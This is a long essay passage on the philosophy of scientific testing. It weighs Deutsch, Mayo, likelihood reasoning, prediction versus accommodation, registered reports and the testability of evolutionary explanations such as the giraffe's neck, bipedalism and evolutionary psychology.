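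The same paper shows how an experiment can refute a theory that allows every result. Suppose one theory allows any of several results, while its rival allows only the first. Experimenters repeat the experiment and get the first result every time. This doesn't contradict the permissive theory, but only its rival explains the regularity, so Deutsch counts the permissive theory as refuted, at least for now. Something similar happened to the vague explanation when flies kept coming. Deutsch would not put it that way, because he thinks that observations never support a theory or make it more probable, but only create problems for its rivals.

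### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, likewise writes in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004) that knowing how well data fit a hypothesis is not enough. We also need to know how often such a good fit would turn up if the hypothesis were false.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) restates the two parts of her criterion. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would have passed less well if it were false. That probability, the severity of the test, measures how thoroughly someone has probed the claim for errors, not how probable the claim is.

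In one of her examples, a plant discharges water that should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings, which average 152. Such averages vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the true temperature were 150, about 98 per cent of samples would average less than 152, so the claim that the water is hotter than 150 passes with a severity of 0.98. The severity is 0.84 for "hotter than 151" and only 0.16 for "hotter than 153".

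Comparing likelihoods can give a different impression. The readings are about 4.5 times as probable if the water is at exactly 153 degrees as if it is at exactly 150. Both calculations are correct. The likelihoods show that 153 is a better guess than 150, while the severity shows that the inspectors have no good reason to think the water is hotter than 153. The distinction matters because the discharge becomes an emergency for wildlife at 153 degrees (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022, *A Bayesian perspective on severity*).

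When researchers state two rival hypotheses in advance and one of them is true, likelihoods do protect against error. If the vague explanation of the flower's smell is true, the ratio in favour of the sharp one will be 2.4, 0.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, which averages exactly 1. This holds in general:

$$\sum_x P(x \mid V)\,\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(x \mid V)} = \sum_x P(x \mid S) = 1$$

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 10 at most a tenth of the time. So the botanist has at most a 1 in 10 chance of finding 10-to-1 evidence for the wrong explanation.

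This protection disappears when people choose the hypothesis after seeing the data. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who observed that every hypothesis has the rival "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That rival has a likelihood of 1. Many just-so stories fit this description, so comparing likelihoods alone would rank the worst kind of explanation first.

Mayo's practical example is a medical researcher whose trial shows no benefit and who then searches the data for a group of patients who did better on the treatment. Mayo compares the researcher to a Texan who shoots at a wall, draws a target round the closest cluster of holes and calls himself a marksman. Suppose the treatment is useless and the researcher looks at 20 separate groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success. The chance of at least one apparent success is $1 - 0.95^{20}$,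 or about 64 per cent. The claim about the successful group fits the data well, but the search would probably have produced a claim that fitted even if the treatment did nothing.

### The seasons, judged three ways

Suppose a Greek who has never heard of the southern hemisphere is comparing the myth and the tilt as explanations of the seasons, and travellers report that the seasons there are reversed. Their report would be nearly impossible if the original myth were true and certain if the tilt explanation were true, so the likelihoods overwhelmingly favour the tilt. The tilt explanation has also passed a fairly severe test, because it would have failed if the seasons came from anything that warms and cools the whole Earth at once. Deutsch would have preferred the tilt even before the travellers came back.

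Suppose the Greek repairs the myth, so that Demeter sends the heat south. This version also predicts reversed seasons with certainty. The likelihood ratio between the repaired myth and the tilt is therefore 1, and the report of reversed seasons no longer favours either. Deutsch rejects the repaired myth because the Greek could have adapted it to any report. It also fails Mayo's criterion, because a storyteller who adjusts the myth to whatever travellers say will always produce a myth that fits.

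Deutsch and Mayo disagree about forecasts that come without an explanation. For Mayo, "It will be warm in Sydney next January" passes a severe test if Sydney might well have been cold. Deutsch sees no value in such forecasts, and says that someone who projects a trend without explaining it might as well say that a wizard did it.

Likelihoods can deal with the repaired myth if we apply them to everything the storyteller might have said, and not just to the version that survived. Let $F$ be the claim that some version of the myth is true, and let $w_i$ be the share of belief that version $M_i$ had before the travellers returned. Then:

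$$P(E \mid F) = \sum_i w_i\,P(E \mid M_i)$$

If the goddess could as easily have given the south the same seasons, opposite seasons or none at all, each version of the myth has a share of 1/3. The myth as a whole then has a likelihood of 1/3 for reversed seasons, while the tilt has a likelihood of 1. Each version makes a definite prediction, but the myth as a whole is as vague as the unspecified explanation of the flower's smell. This seems to be the best account of what is wrong with a story that is easy to vary.

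The same calculation weakens the medical researcher's claim. Suppose the data are 15 times as likely if only the chosen group benefits as they are if nobody benefits, but the same ratio averages only 0.3 for the other nineteen groups. The average over all twenty is about 1, so the search as a whole is no evidence that the treatment works for anyone.

Mayo objects to giving a dredged-up claim a low initial probability. She argues that the problem is that the search was a poor way of finding errors, not that the claim is hard to believe. Averaging meets part of her objection, since it takes account of everything the researcher might have reported. But it works only if the reader knows how many groups the researcher examined, and storytellers rarely mention the versions they discarded.

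### Where do the probabilities come from?

The probabilities in the flower example were made up, and critics say that this is typical. The blog essay *Probabilities and Just-So Stories* (2025) argues that philosophers now tell just-so stories with numbers in them. A probability compares some possibilities with all of them, so anyone who states a probability needs to know what the possibilities are and have a way to measure them. The essay's example is the argument that minds are more probable if something exists beyond nature than if nothing does, although nobody has determined how many possible worlds contain minds.

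People can sometimes get the numbers by counting. The botanist, for example, could record the first visitors to other plants that flies are known to pollinate. In other cases, a rough range is enough. A fly is evidence for the sharp explanation as long as the probability of a fly under that explanation is more than 1/3, so the botanist doesn't need to know whether the figure is 0.5 or 0.9. Yudkowsky's test needs no figures. Spee didn't have to estimate how many witches there were to see that a good life and an evil life cannot both be signs of guilt if nothing in between suggests innocence.

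But these replies don't cover every case. One example is the claim that religion evolved to hold groups together. There is no set of similar species in which to count how often religion appears, and people could reasonably disagree even about whether this claim makes human religion more or less probable than a rival account does. When someone can get the verdict they want by choosing the numbers, the observation doesn't help decide between the accounts.

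### Compared with what?

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that testing is always contrastive, meaning that researchers can test a hypothesis only against a rival. A tiny likelihood counts against a hypothesis only if some other hypothesis has a larger one. For example, any particular order of a pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $8 \times 10^{67}$ after a fair shuffle, but nobody concludes from this that the shuffle was unfair.

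On this view, critics have work to do as well as storytellers. A critic who calls the feeding explanation of the giraffe's neck a just-so story also needs to propose another explanation, such as fighting between males, and find an observation that is more probable on one than on the other.

Sober offered his criterion as an improvement on falsifiability. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objects that its restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are too weak. The worry is serious because, with enough freedom to choose assumptions, a storyteller could make almost any two stories predict different things and so count both as testable.

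A hypothesis can also be favoured only because its rival is weak. Van Dongen and colleagues note that a single white swan is enough to favour "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black". Mayo replies that this is almost no evidence about whether the figure is 90 per cent. Even if only 30 per cent of the swans in a sample were white, the 90 per cent claim would still be favoured, because any white swan rules out the rival claim. She wants researchers to test a claim against its denial, which here includes every other percentage.

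That is a better standard when the alternatives form a neat list, as percentages and temperatures do. It is much harder to apply to an explanation of origins. If the feeding explanation of the giraffe's neck is false, the true explanation could be a known rival or one that nobody has thought of, and it is unclear how probable the known facts would be under an explanation nobody has thought of. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes the general complaint that Mayo gives no method for calculating the probability of data when a hypothesis is false. *Error and Inference* (2011) adds that, once someone has supplied a model of what happens when the hypothesis is false, comparing likelihoods might work just as well.

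Mayo's answer is to test small claims rather than whole theories. During the eclipse tests of Einstein's theory, she says, astronomers first asked whether starlight bends by more than the Newtonian prediction, which was half of Einstein's, and then whether the sun's gravity was the cause. Physicists proposed several other causes that would have saved Newton's theory. Some of these fitted the data better than Einstein's theory did, and physicists had to refute each one separately. A really stringent measurement came only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars. At every stage, only limited parts of Einstein's theory had passed severe tests.

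The same approach would suit the giraffe. Zoologists can severely test whether males with longer necks win more fights, or whether giraffes feed above the reach of other animals. The explanation of how the neck evolved would then be only as secure as the least tested claim it depends on. Van Dongen and colleagues prefer to keep the explicit comparison but require each hypothesis to make specific predictions, which makes the comparison harder to win. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one forecaster says that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another says that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has 4,060 possible sets of three rainy days, and only one of them would make the second forecaster right.

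### Measuring how easily a story can change

Deutsch gives no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, and his listeners have disagreed about what he means. In *David Deutsch*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took him to mean only that an explanation should have no unnecessary details. Another replied that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary details but is very easy to vary. The second commenter seems right, because someone who believes the statement can explain a theft by saying the thief wanted the money, and a donation by saying the donor wanted to feel generous.

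Deutsch deliberately offers no measure. He says that people can always invent new kinds of explanation, as Darwin did, so no definition could cover them all in advance. He expects a method to help people find mistakes in theories rather than certify them as true. He also accepts that scientists may disagree in good faith about which explanations are bad. They will then pursue different research projects, and the results may persuade one side.

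This is reasonable for scientists who go on to do the research. It is less helpful in an argument about an untested story, where a critic can call any unwelcome explanation easy to vary. Deutsch's practice suggests a remedy. He supported his claim that the Greek myth was easy to vary by producing a variant, Persephone's revenge. A critic who can't produce a variant that explains the same facts hasn't yet shown that the explanation is easy to vary.

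Being hard to vary also does not make an explanation true, as Deutsch acknowledges. One false example is the idea that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. It is simple, relies on the well-known fact that things are warmer near a fire, and leaves little room for adjustment. But if it were true, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time, and the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter.

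## Must a prediction come before the fact?

If a fact could support an explanation only when the explanation came first, a Greek who heard from the travellers and then had Demeter send the heat south would rightly earn no credit for matching the southern seasons. But most evolutionary and social explanations would also start with no support. People knew about giraffes' necks long before anyone explained them by natural selection, and people who explain a custom or a social trend nearly always know about it beforehand.

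Philosophers call fitting a hypothesis to known facts *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that facts support a hypothesis more when it predicted them than when it was fitted to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over this view to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. William Whewell argued that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists gave them so much weight.

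In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side and explained why Whewell's view seems right. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, while someone who proposes one to fit the data may have no other reason. Keynes thought the hypothesis gets its extra support from that prior reason. If the hypothesis was only a guess, the luck of having made it before seeing the data "adds nothing whatever to its value".

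### Mercury's orbit

The best-known case against the rule is the orbit of Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift, but Newton's theory leaves about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915. His general theory of relativity implies an extra shift per orbit of:

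$$\Delta = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ give the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. The result is about $5.02 \times 10^{-7}$ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, which brings the total to 43 seconds of arc.

The philosopher John Worrall uses this case to argue that predictions do not always count for more than explanations of known facts. Astronomers knew the figure before Einstein developed his theory, yet it is some of the best evidence for relativity. They had already measured every quantity in his formula for other purposes, so he had nothing to adjust to make it fit. But those who blamed an unseen planet could choose its mass and orbit to produce 43 seconds, and could have produced 60 just as easily, so the figure does not support their explanation.

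Worrall's other example is the fossil record. Darwin's theory leads us to expect fossils, while creationists can accommodate them by supposing that God drew pretty pictures in the rocks. People knew about fossils long before Darwin, so timing can't explain why they are better evidence for his theory than for creationism.

### Was the fact needed to build the hypothesis?

Worrall and his colleague Elie Zahar proposed asking whether someone used a fact to build the hypothesis, rather than when people learned the fact. A fact that nobody used this way is "use-novel", however old it is. In a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Worrall argues for some such restriction because people can work any core idea into a system with the right consequences. If getting the facts right were enough, the facts would never favour one core idea over another.

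He illustrates the restriction with the wave theory of light. When light of one colour passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark bands on a screen. According to the theory, the bands are $\lambda L/d$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $L$ the distance to the screen and $d$ the distance between the slits. But the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light does not follow from the theory. It is a free parameter, a number that someone has to fill in from data.

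Suppose light passes through two slits 0.5 millimetres apart and forms bright bands 1.18 millimetres apart on a screen 1 metre away. A physicist who treats light as a wave will calculate a wavelength of 590 nanometres (billionths of a metre). If the bands had been 1 millimetre apart, the physicist would have calculated 500 nanometres and accepted it just as readily. So the measured spacing supports the figure of 590 only if there is already good reason to think that light is a wave, and it gives no further reason to think so.

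In the next experiment, which uses a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide, the theory predicts the first dark line at $\lambda L/a$ from the centre, where $a$ is now the width of the slit. The wavelength is already fixed, so this distance comes to 5.9 millimetres and the physicist has nothing left to adjust. A line at 4 millimetres would be a serious problem for the theory, whether someone performs the experiment tomorrow or finds the result in an old notebook.

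The feeding explanation of the giraffe's neck has a free parameter, the height of the leaves that ancestral giraffes needed to reach. If giraffes had necks a metre shorter, a storyteller could say that the useful leaves were a metre lower. The storyteller is therefore using the neck's length to set the height of the leaves, which doesn't test the explanation.

Colin Howson showed that a fact used to build a hypothesis can still support it, although some philosophers have said it never can because it had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets at random from an urn, replacing each one, and gets 620 black ones. We can use these draws to build the hypothesis that about 62 per cent of the tickets are black, give or take 3 points, and they also support it very well. Here we already know that the urn contains tickets and that the draws were random. We don't know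 as surely that giraffes' necks grew long for feeding. If we did, their length might be good evidence of how high the leaves were.

A common objection to Worrall's proposal is that it makes the evidence for a theory depend on its author's private history. An earlier version of Einstein's theory, for example, gave only 18 seconds for Mercury, and he later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it, so in one sense he did use the fact. In his later work, Worrall avoids the problem by asking whether anyone *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes his view about the logical relation between theory and evidence, and the author's history is only a clue to it. This version seems right, and it makes the question easier to settle, because a critic can check a story for adjustable parts without knowing what its author was thinking.

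### Why an advance prediction can still be impressive

Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment that seems to favour Whewell. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results beforehand and is right about the first 99. Both predict heads for the last toss, but almost anyone would rather bet with the second person.

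The chance of guessing 99 coin tosses correctly is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$, so someone who predicted them all is far more likely to have a reliable method, such as a trick coin. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In this version, the person who only watched the tosses is nearly as believable as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Timing mattered in the original example only because it provided evidence that the list of tosses did not. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall concludes that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

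In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) point out that whether a hypothesis came before or after the data can reveal overfitting. Real data contain noise, meaning random variation that will not recur. An overfitted hypothesis matches the data so closely that it also matches the noise, and so it does badly on new data.

Suppose a botanist counts the flies on five plants that have between one and five flowers each. She fits a straight line to the counts by the usual method of least squares, which gives two flies per flower. She also fits a curve with five adjustable numbers, which is enough to pass through every point. Then she counts the flies on six new plants:

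| Flowers | Flies, first plants | Straight line | Curve | Flies, new plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 6 | – | 12 | −2 | 11 |

The curve fits the first five plants exactly, while the line is off by a total of four flies. On new plants with the same numbers of flowers, the line is off by three flies and the curve by five, because the curve also fits quirks of the first plants that the new ones don't share. For a plant with six flowers, the curve predicts minus two flies.

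The botanist could have suspected this before counting again. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that we can estimate how well a model will predict new data by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the old data, at its best fit, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters $k$:

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best fit}) - k$$

If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one fly, the first term is minus half the sum of the squared errors, plus a constant that is the same for both models. Leaving out that constant, the line scores $-2 - 2 = -4$, because its squared errors add up to 4 and it has two parameters. The curve has no errors and five parameters, so it scores $0 - 5 = -5$. The line scores slightly higher, although it fits the old data less well.

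Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before proposing a theory, while Penny Predictor proposes hers after seeing only part and then predicts the rest. If we can score both theories as above, it doesn't matter how much of the data each scientist saw beforehand. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

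Readers of just-so stories are usually closer to the second situation, since they know what the story says but nobody can count its parameters. When Morton and colleagues supposed that spare female bluebirds were common in one species and scarce in another, they added something like an adjustable parameter, but there is no agreed penalty for it. A successful prediction about something else is then the best available sign that the story was not just fitted to the quirks of the case it was invented for.

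### Hypotheses written after the results

Prediction helps readers judge an explanation only if they can tell what was predicted. In *HARKing*, the psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) described a practice that prevents this, in which researchers present a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. The name stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of HARKing were common, although researchers widely disapproved of it. According to *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), researchers whose results defy expectations can follow the psychologist Daryl Bem's published advice and rewrite their hypotheses to match the results.

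Kerr conceded that the balance of HARKing's harms and benefits was an open question, and Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve potential harms that Kerr listed. *When Does HARKing Hurt* separates three practices, and Worrall's criterion helps to judge them. If a researcher builds a hypothesis from the results, those results can't test it. If the researcher finds an old hypothesis in the literature that matches the results, they may still support it, since its inventor didn't need them to devise it. But a long enough search of the literature will turn up a match for almost anything. If the researcher leaves out hypotheses that failed, the surviving ones may be real predictions, but readers can't tell how many failed.

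Registered reports are meant to stop researchers from presenting after-the-fact explanations as predictions. A journal reviews the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the researchers have any results. If it approves, it promises to publish the paper whatever they find. Over 300 journals now offer the format. In ordinary preregistration, by contrast, researchers post a dated plan online, often without anyone reviewing it.

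In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports, as Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) recount in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*.

The figure of 96 per cent is hard to believe. Let $t$ be the share of hypotheses that are true, and suppose that studies detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time, a common target, and report a false one 5 per cent of the time. The share of supported hypotheses should be:

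$$0.8t + 0.05(1-t)$$

Even if every hypothesis were true, this would be only 80 per cent. If half were true, it would be 42.5 per cent, close to the figure for registered reports, though other combinations would give the same result.

So something is removing failures from the ordinary papers, but HARKing need not account for the whole gap. Journals may reject negative results, and researchers may not submit them. Chambers and Tzavella add that researchers who are sure of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. The gap was similar for original research and for replications, which repeat earlier work, so a larger share of replications among the registered reports is unlikely to explain it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) concludes that the comparison cannot identify the cause.

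Later studies have matched the papers more closely. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. She also checked 12 papers of each kind for HARKing and found some evidence of it, but only in the ordinary papers. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science, but could find only ten registered reports.

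Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and found no difference in how often the results were positive. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found a small difference among sports science papers published in 2024. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found a large difference in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. The registry it examined reviews each plan and usually asks for changes.

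| Study | Field | Kind of registration | Supported, registered | Supported, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Psychology | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Sport and exercise | Registered reports | 70% | 86% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Psychology | Plan posted online | about 68% | about 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Sports science | Mostly a plan posted online | 45% | 56% |
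| Wiseman and Watt | Parapsychology | Plan reviewed by the registry | 16% | 47% |

The studies counted hypotheses in different ways, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. None randomly assigned researchers to register. Still, they suggest that posting a plan does little unless someone checks it. Bennett and colleagues looked up the plans behind 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis. For 93 of them, the plan contained either no hypothesis or a different one.

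The parapsychology figures are the most useful for judging stories. If psychic powers do not exist, nearly half of the unregistered hypotheses were supported even though the effects they predicted were not real. Even among registered hypotheses, the figure was 16 per cent, well above the 5 per cent expected by chance. This may be because of flaws in the experiments or because eight registered studies had not yet posted results.

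On the other side, Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodated data can be more trustworthy, because someone who has already predicted a result has a motive to manipulate or invent it. This is a real advantage, and one reason to prefer registered reports, which remove much of the motive by guaranteeing publication. But it concerns whether the data are genuine, so it does little to support explanations of facts nobody doubts, such as the giraffe's long neck.

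### Finding a test for a story about a known trait

A prediction can come after the fact, but a story needs support from at least one fact that its author didn't need to construct the story. To find such a fact, researchers have to set aside everything used to construct the story and work out what else follows from it.

The rotting-flesh smell of the desert flower can't be used to test a story that was devised to explain it. Nor can the scarcity of bees, if that was why someone thought of flies. But each story has further consequences that can be tested. If the smell is there to attract pollinating flies, the flower gains little by producing it after pollination. If it is there to repel grazing animals, it should last while the seeds ripen, when the plant still needs protection. Even if botanists recorded a century ago how long the smell lasts, their record would be a fair test, provided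 that neither story was adjusted to fit it.

Explanations of social trends can be tested in the same way. Suppose someone blames rising rents for a fall in a country's birth rate. The national fall can't test this, but figures for each town can, even if they are ten years old. If births fell just as much where rents stayed flat, that would be evidence against the explanation.

An author may half remember old facts and shape the story to fit them without noticing. Syed and Frankenhuis say that researchers can write registered reports about existing data if they declare what they already know about it. Another precaution is to build the story from half the cases and test it on the rest. The person with the theory about rents could work out the details using the northern towns, write down what the southern figures should look like, and only then look at them.

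## Can explanations of the distant past be tested?

An explanation of an old trait can be tested only if some relevant evidence survives, and most such evidence is lost over time. Nobody can observe how the ancestors of giraffes fed or fought, for example. Bones, DNA and living relatives remain, but critics disagree about whether these are enough. The philosopher Subrena Smith and the anthropologist Richard J. Smith have argued that they are not enough to test some popular explanations.

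### The matching problem

Evolutionary psychologists explain present behaviour by mental mechanisms that selection produced in prehistory and that people have inherited. Subrena Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that such an explanation succeeds only if researchers can show three things:

1. A mechanism in living people corresponds to one that prehistoric people had.
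2. The present mechanism descends from the prehistoric one.
3. It has kept the function for which selection favoured the prehistoric one.

She calls the difficulty of showing all this the *matching problem*, and concludes that evolutionary psychology in its current form is impossible. Her objection differs from the charge that the field's hypotheses cannot be refuted. Researchers have refuted several by studying living people, but such studies cannot by themselves show what a prehistoric mind was like.

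One of her targets is the claim that men evolved to be more sexually jealous than women because a man can't be sure that his partner's children are his. Even if surveys found more jealousy in men everywhere, and prehistoric men were jealous too, there could still be no inherited mechanism for it, because similar experiences can produce similar minds in every generation. It is easy to mistake a learned ability for an inherited one. If everybody had been able to read for so long that people had forgotten illiteracy, reading would look like an adaptation, because it would be a complex and very useful ability that everyone had.

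Some evolutionary psychologists infer an ancient psychological mechanism from the problem it had to solve. They reason, for example, that our ancestors had to escape predators, so selection must have given them a mechanism for escaping. Subrena Smith replies in *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020) that people can divide such a problem however they like. Escaping predators might be one problem or several, such as noticing a snake and outrunning a leopard, and each of these can be divided again. Researchers who choose how to divide the problem therefore also choose how many mechanisms they will find.

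She thinks that matching behaviours instead of mechanisms does not help, because two behaviours with the same effect may have different mental causes. Matching behaviours by their evolved function would assume that they evolved for something, which is what researchers set out to prove. Matching them by the mechanisms that cause them would be circular, because researchers know the mechanisms only through the behaviours.

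Biologists can often test explanations of how bodies evolved better than explanations of how minds did. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, gives the vertebrate heart as an example. Fossils show that early vertebrates had similar hearts, many of their descendants still have them, and models show that hearts with certain properties pump blood more efficiently. Thoughts leave no fossils, and a cast of the inside of a skull shows the surface of the brain but not its internal structure. Past behaviour is also harder to infer from living species, because even neighbouring communities of chimpanzees can behave differently.

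Maung raises the same problem for explanations of depression. One hypothesis is that depression is a breakdown of the mechanism that regulates sadness. Another is that low mood once stopped people from abandoning a project too soon, but does not suit modern life. A third is that low mood still helps people concentrate on a difficult problem. These hypotheses contradict one another, yet all three fit the fact that people become depressed.

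### Is the standard too strict?

In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), Jerry Coyne objects that it is impossible to show that a trait was adaptive in our ancestors, "as it is for all traits in all creatures". He thinks researchers should build confidence gradually by comparing humans with other primates and testing new predictions. For example, they could check whether men are still the more jealous sex in societies where people do not connect sex with reproduction. In *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker adds that the argument against evolutionary psychology would rule out even the evolutionary explanation of why parents protect their children.

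The anthropologist Edward Hagen's reply in ProSocial World is the most damaging because it uses Subrena Smith's own example. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye. Her evidence is that the reflex is automatic and found in birds and all groups of mammals, that biologists understand how it works, and that animals which rely on sight need some such protection. Nobody observed our ancestors blinking, but if comparing species is enough to show that they did, the same method could show that they had other mental traits we share with related species, such as spatial memory or attachment between mothers and infants.

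The dispute depends on what "show" means. Olson and Arroyo-Santos point out that every evolutionary explanation relies on ancestors nobody has observed. If showing requires observation, nobody can show that any trait is an adaptation, not even the heart. If inference from good evidence is enough, we can show that the blink is an adaptation, and perhaps some parts of human psychology too. Subrena Smith says she is holding evolutionary psychology only to biology's normal standard. She may be, but that does not support her conclusion that the whole field is impossible.

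Her argument is stronger for traits that only humans have, which Hagen accepts are difficult. Chimpanzees have no language, so we can't use comparison with them to work out whether our ancestors' language was an adaptation or a by-product of other abilities. Genetic evidence may eventually help. Rare mutations in the gene FOXP2 disrupt the development of language, and stretches of DNA that regulate the gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But genes have several effects, and selection may have favoured one unrelated to language. Pinker points out that this kind of evidence is clearest when one gene has a large effect, whereas most differences in behaviour depend on many genes with tiny effects.

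Hagen also argues that extra requirements make a hypothesis more testable because they give it more ways to fail. This is true only of requirements that someone can check. A requirement about the thoughts of people who died 100,000 years ago doesn't make a hypothesis more testable unless those thoughts left some trace.

### Traits that evolved only once

Richard J. Smith's doubts about evolutionary explanations apply to skeletal traits as well as psychological ones. His 2016 paper, *Explanations for adaptations, just‐so stories, and limitations on evidence in evolutionary biology*, lists ten obstacles to explaining why a trait evolved. For instance, the fossil record preserves only parts of skeletons, and its time scale is so coarse that it probably misses important events. The trait also may not be an adaptation.

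Smith and Wood (2017), in *The principles and practice of human evolution research*, argue that the difficulty becomes insurmountable when a trait is unique. Researchers test whether one thing caused another by comparing cases where the supposed cause was present with cases where it was absent. If only one lineage has the trait, the trait correlates perfectly with everything else unique to that lineage, so an explanation that names any of those features as the cause will fit the single case.

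Smith and Wood's main example is bipedalism, walking on two legs. *How scientists perceive the evolutionary origin of human traits* lists many of the explanations. Walking upright may have helped our ancestors see over tall grass, reach low branches, pick up small pieces of food, stay cooler in the sun, travel further on less energy, or carry food, weapons or babies. It may also have begun in the trees, among apes that walked along thin branches while holding on with their hands. Smith and Wood think fossils could show when, where and in what order the skeleton changed. They say *why* it changed is unknowable, and that the question belongs to history and not to science.

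They support this by comparing it to the meteorite that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. Scientists agree that it struck, but do not ask why it landed in Mexico rather than Siberia. The comparison seems wrong to me as stated, because asking why our ancestors stood up is more like asking why the dinosaurs died out.

An explanation of an event that happened only once can be tested by looking for other effects of the proposed cause. Geologists traced the extinction of the dinosaurs to a meteorite impact by looking for its other effects, including a crater, a layer rich in the rare metal iridium, and quartz deformed by the shock.

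Smith and Wood reply that bipedalism left "no traces other than the event itself". But some of the proposed causes should have left traces. If our ancestors stood up to free their hands for making stone tools, the tools should be about as old as upright walking. Scientific American's *Fossils Upend Conventional Wisdom about Evolution of Human Bipedalism* dates the first upright members of the human family to between seven and five million years ago, before anyone made stone tools. This is strong evidence against the stone-tool explanation, but not against explanations that involve carrying food or wooden sticks, which would have rotted.

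Smith and Wood themselves also say that whether a trait is unique depends on how researchers classify it. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* points out that birds walk on two legs and some lizards run on them. Comparing these animals can show what upright walking requires, such as placing the feet almost directly beneath the body, but it is less useful for explaining why an ape would start walking upright. An interview in Nautilus' *What made early humans smart* raises the possibility that bipedalism evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, which would give researchers more than one case to compare.

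Smith and Wood also warn that the best explanation available today may be only the best that anyone has thought of. This warning is harder to answer, because researchers in 1950 recognised far fewer species in the human family than researchers did in 1990, and the list has grown again since. It is a good reason for modesty, but it applies to most sciences, and researchers can still rule out explanations they already have.

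### How a trait could have evolved, and how it did

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of explanation that just-so stories tend to blur. A *how-possibly* explanation describes a way something could have happened, given what else we know. A *how-actually* explanation describes how it did happen, which requires evidence of the steps.

In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger produced a well-known how-possibly explanation of the eye. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and worked out a route to an eye with a lens, like a fish's. The route had 1,829 steps. Each changed some measurement by 1 per cent, and each made vision slightly sharper. They assumed weak selection, which would change a measurement by only 0.005 per cent per generation. The number of generations $n$ is then given by:

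$$1.00005^n = 1.01^{1829}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{1829 \ln 1.01}{\ln 1.00005} \approx 364{,}000$$

For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years. The calculation is a good answer to people who say eyes did not have enough time to evolve. It does not show that any real eye evolved by this route, and Nilsson and Pelger's argument did not depend on showing that.

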